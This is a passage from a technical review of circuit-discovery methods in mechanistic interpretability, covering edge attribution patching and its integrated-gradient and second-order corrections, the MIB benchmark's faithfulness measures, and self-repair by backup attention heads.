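The ROC results support using EAP to shortlist edges, but they don't show that an edge with a score of 0.6 has an effect of 0.6, or that the shortlisted edges work as a circuit. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test can't be used to evaluate EAP on a behaviour that nobody has yet explained.

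### Replacing overlap with faithfulness

Running the selected edges as a circuit tests them without needing a hand-found circuit for comparison. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes this as the main test because researchers study a circuit in place of the full model and may draw false conclusions if the two behave differently. Overlap with a hand-found circuit cannot detect this difference, since it gives every edge equal weight. For example, the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block is essential for many tasks, so omitting it can destroy the behaviour while reducing the overlap by only one edge.

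This happened to EAP on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored that edge too low and also selected many heads with no incoming edges. With 100 or 200 edges selected, removing the disconnected parts left nothing, and the circuit stayed completely unfaithful until the selection reached 1,000 edges.

The paper's remedy is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

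$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The vectors $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. With $m = 5$, the value used in the paper, the first input is one fifth clean and four fifths corrupted, and the last is the clean prompt. An edge whose gradient is near zero on the clean prompt can still receive a high score if it affects the loss at an earlier step. The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient at those inputs is generally not zero. In theory, EAP-IG takes $m$ times as long as EAP.

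The experiments used GPT-2 small and circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges. They compared circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with circuits built from measured patching effects. Edges were selected by greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top $k$ edges. The aim was to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

| Task | Example and expected answer | Faithfulness of the circuits |
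|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to": "Mary" | With logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6, while measured effects soon exceed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | EAP and EAP-IG trail measured effects up to 500 edges, but both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17": a number above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
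| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | EAP fails below 1,000 edges; the other methods do not |
| Category | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG using KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP about half |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout, but better estimates only partly explain why. Its scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects, with correlations always above 0.8, but its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. Over all edges, its ranking was further than EAP's from the ranking by measured effect, and it was closer only among roughly the first 50 edges. Since most edges hardly matter, getting a few important ones right seems to count for more than accuracy across the whole graph.

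The category task also shows a risk of using faithfulness as the target. EAP-IG with KL divergence scored higher than both circuits built from measured effects, but the paper warns that it may have done so by missing important heads that work against the right answer. The cruder indirect-object circuit also lacked heads of this kind.

Overlap and faithfulness can also support different conclusions about whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. For each task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful and ran it on the other tasks. The capital-to-country and category circuits share 58% of the nodes that appear in either. On the capital-to-country task, the category circuit achieved 0.61 of the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, but the capital-to-country circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger,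 which probably explains some of the difference. Two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap of 64%, and each one's circuit worked well on the other. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlate at 0.86, but much of that comes from pairs with almost no overlap or almost complete overlap, and overlap predicts faithfulness poorly for the pairs in between.

### A benchmark for circuit methods

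Researchers had been testing each new method on their own choice of tasks, prompts and metrics. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version. The organizers keep part of the test data private, and for the indirect object task that part contains names and objects absent from the public data.

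Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model perform a task, while others wanted everything that affects its performance, including components that do harm. The benchmark has a measure for each purpose. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalized faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, then

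$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with faithfulness 1.3 improves CPR because it outperforms the model, but worsens CMD because it misrepresents the model. The benchmark approximates both areas by evaluating circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines. Using many sizes prevents any method from benefiting from a lucky threshold.

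CMD is not very informative about small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, although nobody would study a circuit that large. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only about 0.015. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size short of the full model would score 0.75, which is close to what random circuits get.

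The table gives CMD for some of the methods, all using activations from the corrupted prompts. The last column instead gives the area under the ROC curve for recovering a circuit's edges, so higher is better. Mueller and colleagues fixed that circuit in advance and trained a model to solve the indirect-object task through it.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, hard science questions | Known circuit (ROC area) |
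|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average scores on both CMD and CPR. A variant that blends each layer's activations instead was competitive on CMD but slower. A method that learns which edges to keep by training a mask over them was also competitive on CMD but needs more memory. Plain EAP did nearly as well as EAP-IG with blended inputs, and it beat both versions of EAP-IG on the difficult science questions. Methods that select whole nodes did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's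 outgoing edges towards the size of the circuit.

Activation patching measures the exact effect of each edge, yet it did much worse than its approximation on Qwen and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. They also suggest that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating several edges together, a problem that more accurate scores would not solve.

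Also, a method that is better at recovering known edges can be worse at building faithful circuits. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead of those from the corrupted prompt, it recovered the known circuit better than EAP-IG with blended inputs, scoring 0.78 to 0.71. In GPT-2 small, however, its CMD was worse, at 0.29 against 0.03. The CMD comparison is somewhat biased towards EAP-IG, because the benchmark evaluates every circuit with corrupted-prompt activations, which EAP-IG also used in its search.

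### The 2025 shared task

A 2025 shared task invited other researchers to improve on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams on the circuit track.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. It achieved the strongest CPR results, including 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

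Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they selected edges. They resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy search with an optimization over the whole circuit. This gave the strongest CMD results overall, such as 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

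Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output. Their CMD on indirect objects was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, because the best one depends on the measure. The CMD improvements are also small. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best entries scored 0.02 against a baseline of 0.03. None of the three teams covered every combination of model and task, and the organizers did not compare computing costs. These standings date from November 2025, when the leaderboard was still open to new entries.

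A CPR of 2.43 means that, on average over their sizes, these circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the full model, which has a faithfulness of 1. They identify components that help with the task but don't closely match the model's behavior. The same entry's CMD of 0.03 must come from different circuits, because an average distance of 0.03 from 1 would keep the area under the curve between 0.97 and 1.03. One set of edge scores can therefore yield very different circuits, depending on how researchers select edges.

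### When many heads can do the job

The tasks in these tests are reputed to have compact circuits, but other tasks may not. Rai, Moran and colleagues (*Failure by Interference*, 2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close nested parentheses in a line of Python. All the GPT-2 models failed every time the line needed four closing parentheses. Rai and colleagues found many heads and neurons that each promote an answer independently, most of them reliable for only one number of parentheses. One head in CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, was right almost 100% of the time across all four versions of the task, compared with 96% for the full model.

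They then tried to correct the errors by amplifying selected heads. Ranking the heads by how reliably their own output favoured the right token worked well, and amplifying ten heads took GPT-2 XL from 0% to nearly 100%. They also ranked heads by patching effect, using a circuit for each version of the task. This worked about as well in the models with over a billion parameters, but in the three smaller GPT-2 models, amplifying as many as 60 of these heads did not solve the four-parenthesis version.

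In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten most reliable heads gave nearly 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five circuit heads that work at earlier positions in the text cut accuracy to 4%. Gradient errors cannot explain this failure, because Rai and colleagues built the circuits with activation patching. The failure also doesn't show that the circuits were unfaithful, since amplifying a head is a different intervention from ablating everything around it. Evidently, a head can matter to a computation and still lower accuracy when amplified.

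In Pythia-6.9B, the two rankings led to two sets of four heads with no heads in common, and amplifying either set brought accuracy to nearly 100%. A method may find only one of these sets, and its overlap with a published circuit would then depend on which set the earlier researchers happened to find.

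## Attention heads whose effects the gradient misjudges

Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small (L4H11 in Zhang and Wang's notation) is in the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched all 144 heads on 50 indirect-object prompts and found that this head had the seventh-largest effect. Attribution patching ranked it 27th. The gradient estimate of its effect was 0.174, while the measured effect was 0.765, or 4.4 times as large.

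The gradient scores were otherwise good at picking out heads. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, all except head 4.11 also had scores in the top 20. But a researcher who used activation patching to check only the 20 highest-scoring heads, or even the top 26, would have missed it.

### Why a straight line can mislead

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the metric is the square of a single activation, $f(a) = a^2$, and patching moves the activation from 3 to 1. The true effect is $1 - 9 = -8$. The slope at 3 is 6, so the score is $6 \times (1 - 3) = -12$, which is 50% too large in magnitude. The error arises because the score uses the slope at 3 for the whole change, although the slope gets smaller as the activation falls.

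The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for the changing slope. It is half the second derivative times the square of the change:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f''(3)\,(1-3)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 4 = 4$$

Adding it gives $-12 + 4 = -8$, which is exactly right because a square has no higher-order terms.

Patching in the other direction, from 1 to 3, has a true effect of 8, but the slope at 1 is only 2, so the score is 4. The same curve therefore leads to an overestimate in one direction and an underestimate in the other, so the error can depend on whether a researcher is noising or denoising.

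### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found two common causes.

The gradient can underestimate a head's effect when its attention is saturated. A head uses the softmax function to turn its query-key scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. When one key scores far higher than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and small changes to its score hardly affect the weight. Suppose a key's score is 6 relative to the others, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and patching lowers the score to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, to 0.119. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02. Any effect that depends on this attention weight will look about 44 times smaller than it is.

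Kramár and colleagues correct this in a variant they call AtP\*. Instead of using the gradient through the softmax, they recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\text{score} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{A} L$$

Here $A$ is the vector of attention weights and $L$ is the metric. For a key, the correction sums this quantity over all the queries that read it. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, many of the worst misses in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patching changed the attention weights a lot. The correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components there.

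The other cause is cancellation between paths. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

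AtP\* deals with cancellation through a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In the example, suppose the indirect path runs through a single layer of a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 11 rather than 12 to make up for the zero, so the result is 0.1. It equals the true effect here only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant to keep such components from dropping out of the ranking rather than to measure their effects.

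The evidence for cancellation comes from three neurons whose ranks GradDrop greatly improved. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation in its case must have been between indirect paths.

GradDrop needs many backward passes, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depends on the particular prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For averages over many prompts, they suggest the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

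They also give a way to set an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking has missed. After setting aside the highest-scoring components, they patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. If the difference is small relative to the noise, they can reject the hypothesis that the component's effect exceeds a given size. The method relies on the effects of components being roughly additive when they are patched together.

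Kramár and colleagues evaluated only how well their scores rank components, not whether the scores match the size of the measured effects.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the curvature itself, whatever its cause. For an activation that changes by $\delta$, they write the error of attribution patching as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi$$

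The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation's entries, with everything downstream recomputed. The product $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of $\delta$'s size, so it matters little for small changes. In the $a^2$ example, the first term is 4 and the remainder is zero.

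Building a Hessian would take a lot of compute, but the correction only needs the vector $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and differentiating the single number $g \cdot \delta$ in another backward pass gives $H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. For head 4.11, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, closing about two fifths of the gap to the measured effect, and moved the head from 27th to 12th in the ranking.

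Comparing the correction with the original score gives a measure of how far to trust it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|\text{score}|}$$

This reliability score is 4/12 = 0.33 when the activation in the example moves from 3 to 1, and 4/4 = 1 when it moves from 1 to 3. For head 4.11 the score is 1.32, so the correction is larger than the estimate it corrects. Zhang and Wang suggest treating values above 0.3 as a warning.

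On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error that large. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. It rose above 0.97 when the quarter of components whose activations change least was excluded, so many of the misclassified components are ones that patching barely alters.

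Zhang and Wang propose saving compute by correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. They report that, on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. The 28% can't include computing the reliability scores, because each score requires $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, which is the correction. The score seems more useful for deciding which components to measure with activation patching or to correct in several steps.

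### When one step makes things worse

A second-order correction can overshoot if the activation changes a lot. For example, if the metric is $f(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, which rises quickly and then levels off, moving the activation from 0 to 3 has a true effect of about 0.95. The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates 3. The second-order term is −4.5, which brings the estimate to −1.5. This has the wrong sign and a larger error than the uncorrected estimate.

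Splitting the change into $K$ equal steps fixes this. The multi-step version computes the slope and curvature afresh at the start of each step and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\, \delta \right]$$

Here $M$ is the metric and $a_{k-1}$ is the activation at the start of step $k$. With five steps, the estimate in the example is 0.88. In theory, the error bound falls with the square of the number of steps.

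This problem occurred in Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where a single correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48% and five steps lowered it to 18.03%. The errors in the table are averages over the five components with the largest measured effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
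|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The method in the last column moves one head at a time from one activation to the other and averages the gradient along the path, while EAP-IG moves every component together. Zhang and Wang did not run this method on Llama-3.1-8B because they estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

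Integrated gradients should approach zero error as the number of points grows, because adding up the slope along the whole path should give the exact effect of patching a head. Yet on factual prompts, an error of 64% remained on Pythia-410M. On the same model's indirect-object task, the error was no smaller with 35 points (18.5%) than with 10 (17.3%). The metric may change very abruptly somewhere on the path, or the estimated and measured quantities may differ in some other way. Zhang and Wang do not explain the remaining error, and none of their corrections removes most of it on factual prompts.

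The corrections also hardly change the overall ranking of heads. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' scores and their measured effects on indirect objects was 0.568 before a single correction and 0.567 after. The benefit comes from a few heads near the cutoff, such as 4.11, that move into or out of the selected set. On the greater-than task, five steps raised the overlap between the top five heads by score and the top five by measured effect from 70% to 83%.

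It is also unclear how much computation the correction requires. Zhang and Wang describe correcting all components at once with a single product of the Hessian and a vector containing every component's change. But each component's entry in that product also includes its interactions with every other component, which are irrelevant when a researcher patches it alone. Removing these interactions requires a separate product for each component, so the method loses much of its speed.

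### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the downstream network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. For attention heads, this is almost true by definition, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output. That output has already passed through the head's softmax, so any curvature must come from later components. The saturation that Kramár and colleagues found affects queries and keys, which come just before the softmax.

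The claim is more detailed for MLP neurons, but the evidence there is weaker. A neuron adds up its inputs to get a number $z$ and passes it through a curved activation function, so its output is $a = f(z)$. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of this function, $f''(z)$, with the curvature of the metric as a whole. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Using $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$ as a correction gave errors above 750%.

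This comparison leaves something out. By the chain rule, the full second derivative is

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = M'(a)\, f''(z) + M''(a)\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature and the second comes from downstream. The first term includes $M'(a)$, how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Zhang and Wang's correction, as written, omits this factor, so it would fail even if all the curvature were local.

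Some of their other results suggest that, for neurons, much of attribution patching's error is local. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, because the same value reaches the rest of the network. The difference in error must therefore come mostly from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues had patched neurons after the activation function for this reason, and doing so requires no extra computation.

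Gradient estimates are generally more accurate for finer components. For learned features in two layers of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that uncorrected attribution patching estimates had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects.

### Changing the backward pass

The effect of patching a whole layer's output is much harder to estimate, because the patch changes far more at once. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient scores with measured effects for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, using 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects was 0.006 for gradient scores and 0.956 for relevance patching, the method the paper introduces.

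Relevance patching multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient, as attribution patching does, but computes the coefficient with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the predictions of neural networks. It sends a score backwards from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to fixed rules. The rules for transformers mostly treat the curved parts of the network as constants:

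- **Normalization.** The network rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. The rule holds the scaling factor fixed at its value in the current run.
- **Activation functions.** Functions such as GELU multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule keeps the factor fixed.
- **Attention.** The rule holds the attention weights fixed, so that a head's output becomes a weighted sum of what it reads.
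- **Gates.** Where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the rule halves the relevance so as not to count it twice.

The method needs no more passes than attribution patching. It helped most with MLP outputs and the residual stream, and less with attention outputs, perhaps partly because it holds attention weights fixed. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, and a calculation with fixed attention weights leaves out this effect.

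Correlation also doesn't measure scale, since it would still be 1 if every relevance score were half the measured effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore give good evidence that relevance patching recovers the pattern of effects, but less evidence about their size. They also used relevance patching to find circuits of learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which were about as faithful as circuits found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

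GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass for a different purpose. Attention weights sum to 1, so when a patch lowers one weight, the others rise. If other positions carry similar information, this redistribution hides part of the effect. GIM removes the corresponding term from the softmax gradient, so each component's score measures its contribution without this compensation.

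This should help GIM serve its purpose, which is to build faithful circuits. But it moves the scores away from the effect of patching one component, because attention does redistribute in a real patch. Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, measured on the five components with the largest effects. On identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching.

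In a separate test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That test didn't focus on the five largest effects, so GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads while distorting those for the most important ones. AtP\* had an error of 2.9% in the same test, but this figure may not reflect Kramár and colleagues' method, which blocks whole layers in turn. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* and describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes.

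### Learning the errors from a few measurements

Measuring a component's effect exactly also shows how wrong its gradient score was. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses these errors to improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Its method, Guided-AP, works in two ways.

For a single prompt, it relies on the errors of many components having the same sign:

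1. Compute gradient scores for all the components and sort them into eight groups by absolute size.
2. Measure a small sample from every group with activation patching, and take the median error.
3. Spend the rest of the budget measuring the components with the largest scores.
4. Use the measured effect where there is one, and add the median error to every other score.

If most sampled scores are about 0.03 too low, for example, the method adds 0.03 to all the unmeasured ones.

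Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons, with 256 measurements per layer, and compared it with a baseline that spent the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest scores. The average error was lower than the baseline's by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. However, in Gemma both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is mainly in the many smaller effects and would make little difference to a researcher who wants only a short list of important neurons.

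The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead applied the median error of the neurons with the largest scores to the rest, the error went up in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on indirect objects in Gemma.

To correct scores averaged over many prompts, Guided-AP relies on the error in each component's score being similar from prompt to prompt. It measures some components on a set of calibration prompts, calculates the average error for each, and adds it to that component's average score on new prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any measurements on the new prompts. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration uses.

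The correction doesn't always help. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, and on subject-verb agreement it made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to selection bias. They measured heads on the calibration prompts where those heads had large scores, and those errors may not be typical of other prompts.

On 30 groups of prompts in Gemma, Guided-AP was more accurate than the second-order correction and integrated gradients at the settings tested. The two researchers who developed the second-order correction also worked on Guided-AP, so these results need independent confirmation.

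### One method, two robot models

Good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting all the text. They estimated the effect of each layer's attention output on the error of the predicted movement, and measured some of these effects with activation patching.

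The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.49$).

The disagreement was worst for instructions with reversed directions. At four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated small positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were strongly negative. These instructions do not fully explain the disagreement, because the correlation was still only 0.097 without them, although the rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251.

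The movement module in π0.5 receives language through attention layers it shares with the language model, while GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for reading the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't isolate this difference from the many others between the models, so the reason for the failure remains unknown. They also patched the output of whole layers, where gradient estimates tend to be poor, and ran activation patching on only some of the layers. Even so, this partial check exposed the problem in π0.5, which attribution patching alone would not have revealed.

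### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

More accurate scores often lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang tested the multi-step correction on edges, using the circuit benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. It beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures, CPR and CMD, in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where the multi-step correction had a lower CPR than EAP-IG (2.15 compared with 3.29) and a worse CMD than plain EAP (0.054 compared with 0.045).

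Zhang and colleagues state that a low error in the estimated effects of single components does not imply that a circuit built from them is faithful. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, $a \times b$, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either activation alone changes the metric by −1, and the gradient estimates this exactly. The two scores add up to −2, but patching both activations together changes the metric by only −1.

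## Backup heads that hide each other's effects

When Wang and colleagues ablated the three regular name movers of GPT-2 small, other heads made up for almost all of the lost performance. Researchers call this self-repair. More accurate gradient scores can't solve the problem it causes, because when other components make up for a change, the true effect of patching one component is close to zero, and an accurate estimate will be too.

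Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and added up the direct effects of the heads in each group. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits, excluding its influence on later components.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
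| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model, including MLP blocks | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Gong and colleagues credit the backup heads with the recovery, but the backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. Some of the second increase probably comes from the negative name movers, which oppose the answer less strongly once the name movers are gone. The recovery therefore seems to have two parts of similar size, with some heads supporting the answer more and others opposing it less.

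### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention layer and MLP block, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token and the total effect, which is the change in that logit under resample ablation.

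Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, because later layers also lose information. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than that.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. The late MLP blocks lower the top token's logit in the intact model, which the paper calls erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

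Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect predicted the size of the response ($R^2 = 0.92$), and almost all of that response came from weaker erasure.

A toy model shows the difference between erasure and backup. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the contribution of the component to be ablated and $f$ is the response of a later component. Normally $x = u$, and ablation sets $x = 0$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so $y = 0$ with or without the ablation. With a backup, $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ when $x = 0$, so $y$ is always $u$. In both cases, ablating the component doesn't change the output.

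Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training sometimes breaks components even without dropout, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

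### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each model. They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They define

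$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it made up for only part of the loss. It also varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

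Part of the repair doesn't involve any later component. Before the model converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor $S$, which is larger when the stream's values are larger. A head that strongly favours the correct token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it usually reduces the factor, to $S'$. This amplifies everything that remains:

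$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

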